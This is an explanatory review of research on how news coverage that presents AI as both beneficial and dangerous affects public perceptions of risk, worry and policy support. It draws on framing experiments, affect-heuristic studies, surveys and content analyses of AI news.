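# How news coverage of AI's benefits and risks shapes public beliefs about AI catastrophe

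## What two-sided coverage is and how its effects are measured

News coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) often describes the technology as a source of large benefits and of serious danger, sometimes within one article. Communication scholars and political scientists have run surveys and experiments to find out what such coverage does to public opinion. They ask whether people come to think that AI could wipe out humanity, whether people worry more or less about nearer problems such as job loss, and which laws people would back. A typical news item might read like this invented one:

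> Artificial intelligence could help doctors cure diseases that have been incurable for generations, researchers said on Tuesday. Several of the same researchers warned that the technology may also cause human extinction.

A reader learns little more than that two outcomes are possible. "Could" and "may" fit a chance of one in a million as well as one in three, and neither outcome has a date. "Cure diseases" might mean curing one rare disorder or most cancers, and "the end of humanity" might mean that everyone dies or that people survive but no longer decide anything. The item also leaves out how today's chatbots would lead to disaster, which could happen if a system escaped its operators' control or a terrorist used AI to design a virus. Readers fill these gaps themselves, so two people who both find the item alarming may imagine quite different futures. A researcher who asks them only "How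 risky is AI?" will not detect that difference.

### Emphasis and rewording

Two-sided coverage presents AI as both beneficial and dangerous in the same item. A one-sided message gives only AI's benefits or only its risks. These definitions apply to single items, so someone who reads an article only about AI's benefits on Monday and another only about its risks on Thursday has read two one-sided messages.

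A writer who leaves out one side, or gives it a single line at the end, is using an emphasis frame, which stresses some considerations over others and so changes how much weight readers give them. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) contrasts this with an equivalence frame, which puts the same fact in other words, as when one politician says that two-thirds of voters favour a policy and another says that one-third oppose it. If experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 percent, a journalist who writes that humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving is using an equivalence frame, while one who writes about new cancer drugs instead is using an emphasis frame.

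The difference affects how much a researcher can conclude. If two groups read the same fact in different words and then answer differently, the wording is the obvious cause, although Brugman notes that readers may take the choice of words as a hint about the writer's opinion. Groups that read different emphasis frames have also received different information. Some readers may have given more weight to things they already knew while others learned something new, and the two effects look alike in their answers. Critics have therefore urged researchers to drop emphasis frames. The main defence of these frames is that they are realistic, since journalists and politicians do far more than reword facts. About nine in ten of the frames in the political experiments that Brugman and a colleague reviewed were emphasis frames.

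Two emphasis frames recur in research on AI. The social progress frame presents AI as solving problems and improving lives, and the Pandora's box frame presents it as something that may run out of control and end in disaster. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) took both from earlier work on science news. A reader who sees both frames gets a small two-sided message, and theorists of competing frames have asked whether the two then cancel out.

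### Extinction-level harm and everyday harm

Extinction-level harm means human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe caused by AI, such as a system taking control away from people. Many studies call this "existential risk". In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Everyday harm means harm that is already occurring or close at hand, such as a hiring program that marks down women, a translator who loses her clients, a false news story, or a chatbot that encourages a child to hurt himself. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) calls these harms "immediate risks" and includes deepfake pornography among them.

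The border between the classes is blurry. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of systems already in use can make other threats to humanity's survival worse. On that view, misinformation that cripples a government during a pandemic would be both an everyday harm and a step towards catastrophe. Some dangers fit neither class. An AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would not be an everyday harm, but humanity would recover from it.

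Test messages can also blur the distinction. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, the Pandora's box message was a single sentence, in which AI "will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A reader who turned against AI after seeing it might have been thinking of disrupted lives or of the end of humanity.

### Six outcomes

"Concern about AI" can refer to at least six different things. The questions in this table are invented, and all are about one everyday harm, the loss of office jobs.

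| Outcome | What it captures | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived likelihood | How probable the harm seems | How likely is AI to replace half of all office jobs within ten years? |
| Perceived severity | How bad the harm would be if it came | If that happened, how serious would the consequences be? |
| Worry | A feeling about the harm | How worried are you about it? |
| Ranking | Its place among other dangers | Which three of these ten problems matter most? |
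| Policy support | Agreement with a named measure | Do you favour a tax on firms that replace staff with AI? |
| Willingness to act | Readiness to spend time, money or effort | Will you sign this petition? |

A newspaper could truthfully describe the same person as alarmed about AI or indifferent to it, depending on which of her survey answers it printed. A hypothetical respondent might rate human extinction from AI ten out of ten for severity but one out of ten for likelihood. She hardly worries about it and ranks it well below rent and hospitals on a list of national problems. She still thinks the government should require safety tests for powerful AI, because the tests cost her nothing and the worst case is so bad. She has never signed a petition on the subject and does not intend to.

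Experts' answers diverge in the same way. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among respondents' top concerns but twentieth by severity. Part of the gap may arise because experts rated severity only in their own fields but chose their top concerns from all 24 risks. Feelings about a risk may not lead to action, either. The British research in *Analysis of the components of cancer risk perception* linked people's feelings about their cancer risk to their intentions to change their habits, but found no robust link to actual change.

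Salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important, can fall while worry about the issue stays level or rises. If extinction moves up a list of ten problems, another problem must move down, even if nobody has become less worried about it. A researcher who wants to know whether one danger crowds out another should therefore measure both salience and worry. Worry may also affect people's other answers, because under the affect heuristic, people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from one overall good or bad feeling about it.

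A survey question can mix beliefs that should be measured separately. Hoes and Gilardi first asked whether AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, then realized that this wording might mix likelihood with impact. In later studies they asked separately how likely an outcome was within the next ten years and how significant it would be if it occurred. The ten-year limit is useful because without one, a person who expects disaster next year and a person who expects it in three centuries can both answer "very likely". *Public and health professional epidemic risk perceptions*, a review of how researchers had asked people about epidemics, found only three studies that gave any time window.

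Question order also affects the results, so two polls that ask identical questions in a different order could report different levels of alarm. In *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, Meier and Song (2025) asked 1,352 American adults about hazards such as tornadoes and heatwaves, varying the order of the questions. The average answer to the general question "How risky is it?" was 4.08 on a five-point scale when it came first, and 3.74 when it followed detailed questions about likelihood and consequences.

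### Why a poll cannot show that coverage caused a belief

A good poll can establish how many people hold a belief, but it can't show by itself whether news coverage caused that belief. Suppose a poll finds that 60 percent of frequent readers of AI news think extinction-level harm is plausible, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. The difference could arise because the articles persuaded their readers, because people who were already afraid looked for such articles, or because some groups, such as software engineers, both read more about AI and have their own reasons for concern.

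Polling before and after a prominent warning helps a little, because the warning cannot have caused the earlier answers. But other events between the two polls, such as layoffs or the release of a new model, could change people's answers. Pollsters also usually rely on people's memory of what they read, which is poor. Asking respondents whether an article changed their minds doesn't solve the problem, because they may not know or may not want to admit it.

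### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, or no text, before answering the same questions. EGAP, a network of social scientists, explains the logic in its guide *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*. Suppose 2,000 adults take an online survey. A computer randomly assigns half to read a paragraph warning that AI may end humanity, and the other half, the control group, to read nothing. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar on average in age, politics, earlier reading about AI, and traits that nobody measured. Everyone then rates the likelihood of extinction-level harm from 1 to 10.

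If the control group averages 4.0 and the readers of the warning average 4.3, the estimated effect of the warning is the difference, 0.3 points. Another random split of the same people would have given a slightly different figure, so researchers report a range around the estimate. If the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals differ) is 2.5 in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.52.

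That interval is easy to misread. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that if researchers repeated a valid study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true effect. The 95 percent describes the method, not the probability that this one interval contains the true effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports a Dutch test in which only about 2 percent of 562 students and researchers recognised six common misreadings as false.

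A message may have had an effect even if the interval includes zero. A range from −0.1 to 0.5 is consistent with no effect, but also with an effect larger than the 0.3 in the example.

To compare results across studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the difference in means by the standard deviation, which gives Cohen's *d* (here 0.3 / 2.5 = 0.12). By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these benchmarks are arbitrary. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* points out that a programme that reliably lowered suicide rates would matter a great deal even if *d* were only 0.1. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that a small effect can build up if it occurs often. The effects of daily news might build up in this way, but an experiment with one paragraph cannot show whether they add up or fade.

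Testing a one-sided message takes only two groups, but testing two-sided coverage properly takes four. Bingaman and colleagues used four groups for their texts: no frame, social progress only, Pandora's box only, or both in random order. Comparing "both" with "no frame" measures the overall effect of the two-sided message. Comparing "both" with "Pandora's box only" measures how adding good news changes the effect of a warning.

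### Correcting for many tests

Four groups form six pairs, so comparing every pair on six outcomes takes 36 tests, and each can mislead by chance. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its *P* value is 0.05 or less. The *P* value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the message had no effect and every other assumption of the analysis held. By that standard, one test in twenty gives a false positive when the message has no effect. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Multiple Comparisons* calculates that three independent tests have a 14 percent chance of at least one false positive. For 36 independent tests, the same formula, 1 − 0.95³⁶, gives 84 percent.

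The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each *P* value by the number of tests. The hypothetical 0.3-point effect has a *P* value of about 0.007, which would look convincing if it were the only test. With 36 tests, the corrected value is roughly 0.25, and the researchers could no longer call the effect significant.

Bonferroni is strict, especially when outcomes tend to move together, as worry and perceived likelihood probably do. The Holm correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest *P* value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a *P* value exceeds its threshold. EGAP applies both methods to *P* values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.122. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni, but the first two are under Holm. A third method, Benjamini-Hochberg, is less strict than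 either and limits the expected share of false positives among the results that researchers call significant.

Researchers can also register their hypotheses before collecting data, so that readers know how many tests there were. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 across three experiments. If no message had any effect, we would still expect three or four of those tests to be "significant" by chance before correcting for multiple tests.

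### Readers who arrive with a history

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but Diaz, Grady and Kuklinski warn in *Survey Experiments and the Quest for Valid Interpretation* that respondents may have already encountered the message outside the experiment. Many people in a control group today will have heard that AI could kill everyone, so an experiment measures the effect of one more warning. A small difference between the groups may mean that such warnings have little effect, or that earlier warnings had already changed people's beliefs.

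The same words can also convey different messages to different readers. "The end of humanity" may remind one reader of a *Terminator* film and another of a scientist's testimony, and the average effect does not show this difference.

Researchers can study earlier exposure by surveying the same people twice and randomly choosing who reads the message the first time. Diaz and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind on law enforcement, in which people who had not read the message in the first round responded more strongly to it in the second. They add that many researchers can't afford even a short study of this type, and that most still survey their respondents only once.

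## How people judged the risks and benefits of technologies before AI, 1978 to 2021

Long before the first experiments on AI news, psychologists asked people to rate the dangers of nuclear power, pesticides and food colouring. They wanted to know why public fear of a technology often didn't match the number of deaths it caused, and whether people who see a technology as dangerous can also see it as useful. The second question matters most for two-sided coverage, where readers learn about a large benefit and a serious danger within a few minutes.

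### Dread and the unknown

Car crashes kill or injure far more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and their co-authors looked for the qualities of a hazard that produce such reactions. They asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and the members' husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. This method, in which people rate many hazards and researchers look for patterns in the ratings, became known as the psychometric paradigm.

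Some participants judged the risk of dying from each item and others judged its benefit to society. The instructions told each group to ignore the other side. Everyone then decided whether each item's current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to become. An unacceptable risk, the instructions explained, called for serious action such as a law to restrict the activity, so these answers come close to a measure of policy support. Finally, everyone rated each item on nine seven-point scales:

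- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- whether the people exposed know the risk
- whether scientists know the risk
- whether a person can avoid harm by skill or care
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Ratings on several of these scales were correlated, so the researchers reduced them to two dimensions. Hazards high in *dread risk* are catastrophic, likely to kill, and frightening on a gut level. Hazards high in *unknown risk* are new, involuntary and slow to show their effects, and neither scientists nor the people exposed fully understand them. Later studies added lack of control to the dread dimension.

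Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016, *What makes risk acceptable?*) asked 75 Americans almost the same questions online in 2013. Three of their 30 hazards show how ratings can differ from one dimension to another.

| Average rating | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Food colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread (7 = most dreaded) | 5.28 | 2.56 | 2.06 |
| Catastrophe (7 = kills many at once) | 5.97 | 4.10 | 2.56 |
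| Control (1 = uncontrollable) | 2.19 | 4.41 | 4.18 |
| Known to those exposed (7 = not known) | 3.59 | 2.14 | 5.04 |
| Delay (7 = delayed) | 4.39 | 2.23 | 5.65 |
| Perceived risk (lowest-ranked item = 10) | 64 | 50 | 17 |

Participants thought that people understood the risks of food colouring less well than those of nuclear power, and that food colouring took longer to cause harm. They still gave it one of the lowest risk scores on the list, because hardly anyone dreaded it. Dread also influenced risk scores more in 2013 than in 1978.

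People ranked the hazards in nearly the same order in 2013 as in 1978. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the link between how risky people thought an item was and how much they wanted its risk reduced became much weaker. In 1978 the correlations between the two were 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013 they were 0.19 and 0.25, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet the average participant considered that risk close to acceptable. The 2013 participants were 75 online workers who leaned left and earned $3 for about 90 minutes of work, so the change may partly reflect who took part. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that coverage that makes AI seem riskier will also increase support for regulating it.

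### Where AI falls among other hazards

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI and road safety, draws on earlier surveys to describe AI as high in novelty and low in perceived control. Both qualities tend to go with high perceived risk, so AI would sit closer to nuclear power than to cars on the 1978 map.

But that map may be too simple. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on the same nine qualities. Two dimensions again accounted for almost 80 percent of the variation, but nearly all of that came from the first, and the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and lack of knowledge, which should have defined the second dimension, were tied at least as closely to the first. This suggests that most of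 the differences in a large set of hazards lie along one dimension, from calm to dread, and a hazard's position on it correlated at 0.82 with how risky people thought it was. *Public health crisis as a stress test* similarly reports that the nine ratings did not always form the two classic dimensions for COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them.

The scales also suit some AI dangers better than others. Several are about how soon death comes, how likely it is, and how many people die at once. Respondents can apply these to extinction-level harm, which would be the most catastrophic hazard on any list, but not sensibly to a hiring program that marks down women, because that harm doesn't involve death.

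### The affect heuristic, step by step

In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the riskier people thought an activity was, the less beneficial they thought it was. Both judgments correlated with how much they liked the activity. Actual risks and benefits, by contrast, should be unrelated or rise together, because society tolerates some dangerous things that are useful but tends to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

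Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed an explanation:

1. The words "nuclear power" bring images to mind, such as a cooling tower or an evacuated town.
2. Each image carries a good or bad feeling, which the person has acquired from experience.
3. Those feelings give the person a quick overall impression of nuclear power.
4. If someone asks about the risk, the person consults the impression. A bad impression produces the answer "high".
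5. If someone asks about the benefit, the person consults the same impression and answers "low", perhaps without having considered a single fact about electricity.

This is a heuristic, or mental shortcut, because relying on a feeling takes less effort than weighing advantages and disadvantages. It can also mislead, because a fact about a technology's danger changes a person's opinion of its usefulness even if that fact has no bearing on how useful it is.

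Evidence for the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit is mixed. Finucane and colleagues cite the 1978 study among those that found it, but Fox-Glassman and Weber report no significant relationship between average risk and average benefit across the 30 hazards in either 1978 or 2013. In both years, one group rated risk and another rated benefit, so the results could not show whether the same person links the two.

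Alhakami and Slovic's finding also had a rival explanation. People might think carefully about a technology, subtract its risks from its benefits, and base their ratings of both risk and benefit on the result. Someone who concluded that nuclear power does more harm than good would then rate its risk high and its benefit low without relying on any feeling. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to distinguish between the two explanations.

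The first experiment used time pressure. If people rely on feelings when they can't deliberate, time pressure should strengthen the link between their ratings of risk and benefit. Fifty-four first-year psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. Twenty-eight of them had 5.2 seconds for each answer, with an on-screen countdown and a beep if they ran over. The other 26 had no time limit.

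For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between students' ratings of its risk and its benefit. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcohol the two figures were −0.71 and 0.07, and for nuclear power −0.30 and −0.07. The correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. The evidence was weaker when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student across the items, with averages of −0.45 and −0.33 and a difference of borderline statistical significance. The two groups also differed little in speed, as students took 4.4 seconds per risk rating under time pressure and about 5.5 seconds without it.

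The second experiment is more like reading the news. Students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and then rated all three again. (The paper gives the sample as 213 in one place, but its four groups add up to 219.) One group read that the risks were high, another that the risks were low, a third that the benefits were high, and a fourth that the benefits were low. Every text was one-sided, and students were told in the instructions that the technologies had another side that the texts would not cover.

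Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text concerned only safety. There were 12 such comparisons, one for each combination of four kinds of text and three technologies. In ten of them, the rating of the quality that the text didn't mention moved in the direction that the affect heuristic implies. Both exceptions came from texts about low benefits.

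Many students did not respond the way the averages suggest. Each student read three texts, making 657 attempts to change a judgment. Only half of these attempts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 percent of cases, did not change in 31 percent and moved the wrong way in 23 percent. A typical reader's response to a one-sided message is therefore far less predictable than the group's average, even when the message works.

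### The replication and its exception

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the information experiment with about seven times as many people. Their final sample had 1,552 adults, half from the United States and half from Britain. They used the original texts, registered their plans in advance, and excluded people who guessed the hypothesis. Unlike the original analysis, their statistical model accounted for each person rating three technologies.

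The table gives the average change in the rating that each text did *not* address, in points on the ten-point scale.

| Text that people read | Change that the affect heuristic implies | Change that Efendic and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Perceived benefit falls | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Perceived benefit rises | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Perceived risk falls | −0.62 |
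| The benefit is low | Perceived risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The exception was the low-benefit text, which persuaded people that the benefits were smaller but not that the risks were greater. If anything, they rated the risks slightly lower. Efendic and colleagues suggest that a text about modest benefits may be too dull to provoke much emotion. People may also know from experience that useless technologies are rarely dangerous.

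The texts also changed ratings of risk more than ratings of benefit. The gap between readers of the "high" and "low" texts was about half a point larger for risk. Texts about risk also affected benefit ratings more than texts about benefit affected risk ratings, but the researchers attribute most of that difference to the failure of the low-benefit text. The difference was smaller among the "high" texts, as the table shows.

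This replication is strong evidence that information about a technology's risk changes people's opinion of its benefit. It is less certain that feelings cause the effect, because nobody in either version of the experiment measured how readers felt about nuclear power before and after the text. Efendic and colleagues found that the change in one rating helped to account for the change in the other, but careful reasoning could also produce this pattern. They point out that people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". They also found some support for the role of feelings. The link between risk and benefit was stronger among Americans who happened to be in a pleasant mood, and people in a good mood may rely more on mental shortcuts. Few participants were in a bad mood, so the researchers could not test well whether a bad mood weakens the link.

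A story about AI's dangers could lower readers' opinion of its usefulness under either explanation, so the dispute about feelings may matter little to a journalist. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because more time to think should weaken the link between perceived risks and benefits if people are relying on a feeling, but not if they are already calculating a net figure.

### Seventy-one things AI might do

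The clearest parallel for AI is a German survey, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), of 1,100 people chosen to resemble the national population. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, so each statement received about 230 sets of ratings. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. Participants did not read a news item first, so the survey measured existing opinion and did not test the effects of one-sided or two-sided messages.

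| "In 10 years, AI…" | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |
| makes political decisions | −17.0 | 62.8 | −31.3 | −50.2 |
| destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 48.7 | −13.6 | −33.5 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47.0 | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 |
| improves our health | 19.7 | 5.2 | 31.1 | 23.8 |

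People rated the statements they considered riskier as less useful, with a correlation of −0.52. Part of that may come from the choice of statements, since crime is both dangerous and useless to most people. But the correlation was stronger, at −0.64, when the researchers averaged each person's answers and compared people, and those who saw more risk in AI overall saw less benefit in it. Gabbiadini (2024) likewise found that perceived social risk and perceived social value were opposing dimensions in how people see AI. The affect heuristic would produce these correlations, but so would a habit of giving net judgments.

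The link was weaker among AI researchers. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) gave the same statements to 119 academic specialists and found a correlation of −0.30 between perceived risk and benefit. Perhaps people who know a technology well rely less on a general impression of it. The specialists were volunteers, mostly working in Germany, so they may also have differed from the public in other ways.

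The German public rated the destruction of humanity as slightly less risky than the destruction of many jobs. Perceived likelihood does not seem to explain this, because people thought it almost as unlikely that AI would make political decisions, yet gave that a risk score 20 points higher. They also gave the destruction of humanity a less negative benefit score than AI creating valuable works of art, which scored −37.6. Few people can have meant that literally. Half the respondents finished the survey in under ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues say that their method captures quick evaluations, not thorough ones. A low risk score for extinction in such a survey may show that the idea evoked no vivid feeling, and it is poor evidence that people have considered the danger and dismissed it.

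Perceived benefit had more influence than perceived risk on whether people viewed a statement as good or bad overall. This is consistent with the replication, in which risk judgments were easier to change. A person's view of AI may depend mainly on what it can do for her, while her estimate of its dangers changes more easily when she reads something new.

### What this implies for two-sided coverage

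Suppose, using invented numbers, that a story about new medical cures from AI improves a reader's overall feeling by 2 units and a story warning about AI worsens it by 3. Suppose also that feelings add up, and that each unit of bad feeling raises perceived risk and lowers perceived benefit by half a point. A reader who sees only the warning ends with perceived risk up by 1.5 points and perceived benefit down by 1.5. A reader who sees both stories ends with perceived risk up by 0.5 and perceived benefit down by 0.5, despite having read about the cures.

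By contrast, a reader who judged risk and benefit separately would take the cures as evidence of benefit and the warning as evidence of risk, so both ratings would rise. An experiment on two-sided coverage can tell these two kinds of reader apart only if it measures risk and benefit separately, rather than asking a single question about whether AI is good or bad for society.

Real readers probably do some of each, since an article on cures gives them facts as well as a feeling. In the replication, a text about high risk cut perceived benefit by 1.01 points, while a text about high benefit cut perceived risk by only 0.62. This suggests that if an article gave both sides equal space, the warning might have the greater effect.

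A bad feeling about AI as a whole should also make readers more worried about dangers that an article never mentions. Someone who reads about extinction may become more worried about job loss, because both worries draw on the same impression of AI. The distraction hypothesis makes the opposite claim, that attention to extinction-level harm lowers concern about everyday harms.

All of this extrapolates from one-sided messages. Finucane and colleagues remark that the rules by which good and bad feelings combine "remain to be discovered", so simply adding them, as above, is a convenient guess. A reader might instead be swayed by whichever side came last or was more vivid. The British half of the replication included 192 people who read about both risks and benefits, but Efendic and colleagues left them out of the analysis because that condition could not test the inverse relationship. Researchers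 first showed people both sides of AI in 2018.

### One percent of eight billion

An overall feeling is also a poor guide to the size of a danger. As an illustration, suppose that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and that biased software has a 50 percent chance of harming 1 million job applicants. Multiplying probability by scale gives the expected harm:

- 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 million expected deaths
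- 0.50 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 expected cases of harm

The first figure is 160 times the second, even if a death counts no more than a lost job. People who judge a risk by one overall feeling do not multiply its probability by its scale. A reader who can picture a friend's rejection letter may feel more strongly about the software than about the end of the world, which she pictures as a scene from a film. If the chance of extinction fell from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the expected deaths would fall a hundredfold, to 800,000, but she would still picture the same scene.

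The German ratings are at least compatible with this. Across the 71 statements, Brauner and colleagues found almost no relationship between how likely people thought a development was and how risky they thought it was. The correlation was 0.15, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

But there are other reasonable ways to compare dangers besides expected harm. An estimate for hiring software could draw on thousands of past decisions, but there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a 1 percent chance of extinction. A person who gives that number little weight may doubt the estimate rather than misunderstand the arithmetic.

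### Is extinction uniquely bad?

People may also differ about what would be lost in a catastrophe. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied this with 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities. Respondents agreed that humanity should prevent its own extinction. The researchers then used a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone.

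Most people agree that the last outcome, in which everyone dies, is the worst. The researchers wanted to know which step people thought was worse, from no catastrophe to 80 percent dead or from 80 percent to everyone. Four times as many people die in the first step, but the survivors can rebuild. The second step also prevents all later generations from existing, so someone who regards extinction as uniquely bad will pick it. In the basic version of the question, only about 23 percent did.

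People's answers changed with the scenario. When the victims were zebras, about 44 percent thought extinction was uniquely bad. The figure was about 47 percent when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them, and about half when the researchers reminded people of the long-term consequences. It rose to about 77 percent when the researchers told respondents that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future. Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people ordinarily focus on the deaths and suffering of those alive at the time, and answer differently when something draws their attention to the future. The answer people gave to the basic version isn't necessarily a mistake, since philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if future people never exist.

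This complicates the prediction for two-sided coverage. An article that describes a much better future with AI may improve readers' feelings about the technology and so make disaster seem less likely. It may also make extinction seem worse, because readers have a clearer idea of what humanity would lose. If researchers asked these readers only how risky AI is, the two changes could cancel out, and the article would appear to have had no effect.

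## How the news came to present AI as both promise and threat, 2008 to 2026

Researchers use content analysis to study what journalists publish, which they can't control the way psychologists control what participants read in an experiment. They collect articles, write rules for labelling them, have people or software apply the rules, and count the labels. The counts show what readers could have seen, but don't show what they came to believe.

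### Before ChatGPT

Until the mid-2010s, newspapers seldom wrote about AI. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) searched *USA Today*, the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Post* and the *Washington Post* from January 2009 to September 2018. The number of articles on AI rose steeply from 2016. Of the 399 articles that graduate students read and labelled, about a third were mainly about business, and slightly more mentioned a benefit than a risk. Negative articles became more common as coverage grew, and the share that discussed ethics rose from 8 percent in 2017 to 27 percent in 2018. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a smaller study of three newspapers and a cable news network, found mostly positive coverage. Its two most common frames were social progress and Pandora's box.

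In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) ran computer searches on 125,567 articles that mentioned AI in American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They looked for four storylines: a race between rivals, an economic gold rush, a world without work, and killer robots. Only 2.6 percent of the articles contained any of them. Much of the rest was plain business reporting, and the source that used the storylines most often was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. The storylines about killer robots and a world without work peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, and the gold rush storyline peaked in 2018, so by this measure the news moved from threat towards opportunity.

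In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) found that coverage of AI became more critical. They used software to sort 3,098 articles that the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* published between January 2010 and May 2021, and to score each article's tone from its words. They also searched for terms linked to four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and misinformation. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of these risks, and these mentions became more common over the decade.

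The two studies counted different dangers, which may explain the contradiction. In 2015, robot armies and mass unemployment were mostly predictions. By 2019, reporters could write about facial recognition systems that police forces already used. Coverage may therefore have become less apocalyptic and more critical.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles published within six months before or after the launch by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*. They used software to label the type of situation described in each of about 49,000 sentences, such as a warning, and its elements, such as the speaker and topic. They then read samples. After the launch, coverage of AI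 rose tenfold, sentences about AI became more likely to involve danger, and experts and political leaders featured more prominently.

British headlines about AI were often gloomy in early 2023. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, studied 671 headlines that UK outlets published between 1 January and 30 May, the day AI scientists released their statement on extinction. They classed 37 percent as "impending danger" and 26 percent as explanation, and only a minority described benefits of AI. The danger theme covered job losses as well as annihilation, so the 37 percent includes headlines that weren't about extinction. Both left-wing and right-wing papers ran headlines with this theme.

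Full articles in three leading newspapers were more measured. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found that reporters were fascinated by systems such as ChatGPT, but their coverage was more nuanced and critical than the usual complaints about media hype suggest.

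### How often one article gives both sides

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) coded 114 American newspaper and television stories from March to October 2020 for *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They found the social progress frame in 55 percent and the Pandora's box frame in 33 percent. These percentages don't show whether the same stories both praised and criticized AI. Anywhere from none to a third of the stories could have contained both frames.

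Chuan and colleagues found that 25 percent of the 399 articles they studied mentioned both a risk and a benefit of AI, 24 percent only benefits, 22 percent only risks, and 29 percent neither. Among articles that mentioned either, about 35 percent mentioned both. These shares are approximate because the paper elsewhere reports 16 more articles with benefits than these categories contain. The mix depended heavily on the article's subject.

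| Main topic of article | Risks only | Benefits only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and economy | 15 | 51 | 31 | 46 |
| Science and technology | 23 | 24 | 29 | 20 |
| Threats | 13 | 0 | 17 | 4 |
| Ethics | 12 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Half of the articles that were mainly about threats also mentioned a benefit. Business stories were less balanced, with more than three mentioning only benefits for every one that mentioned only risks.

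The share of coverage that gave benefits and risks similar space must be smaller than 25 percent, because that figure would include an article that spent a thousand words on a new cancer scanner and one sentence on privacy.

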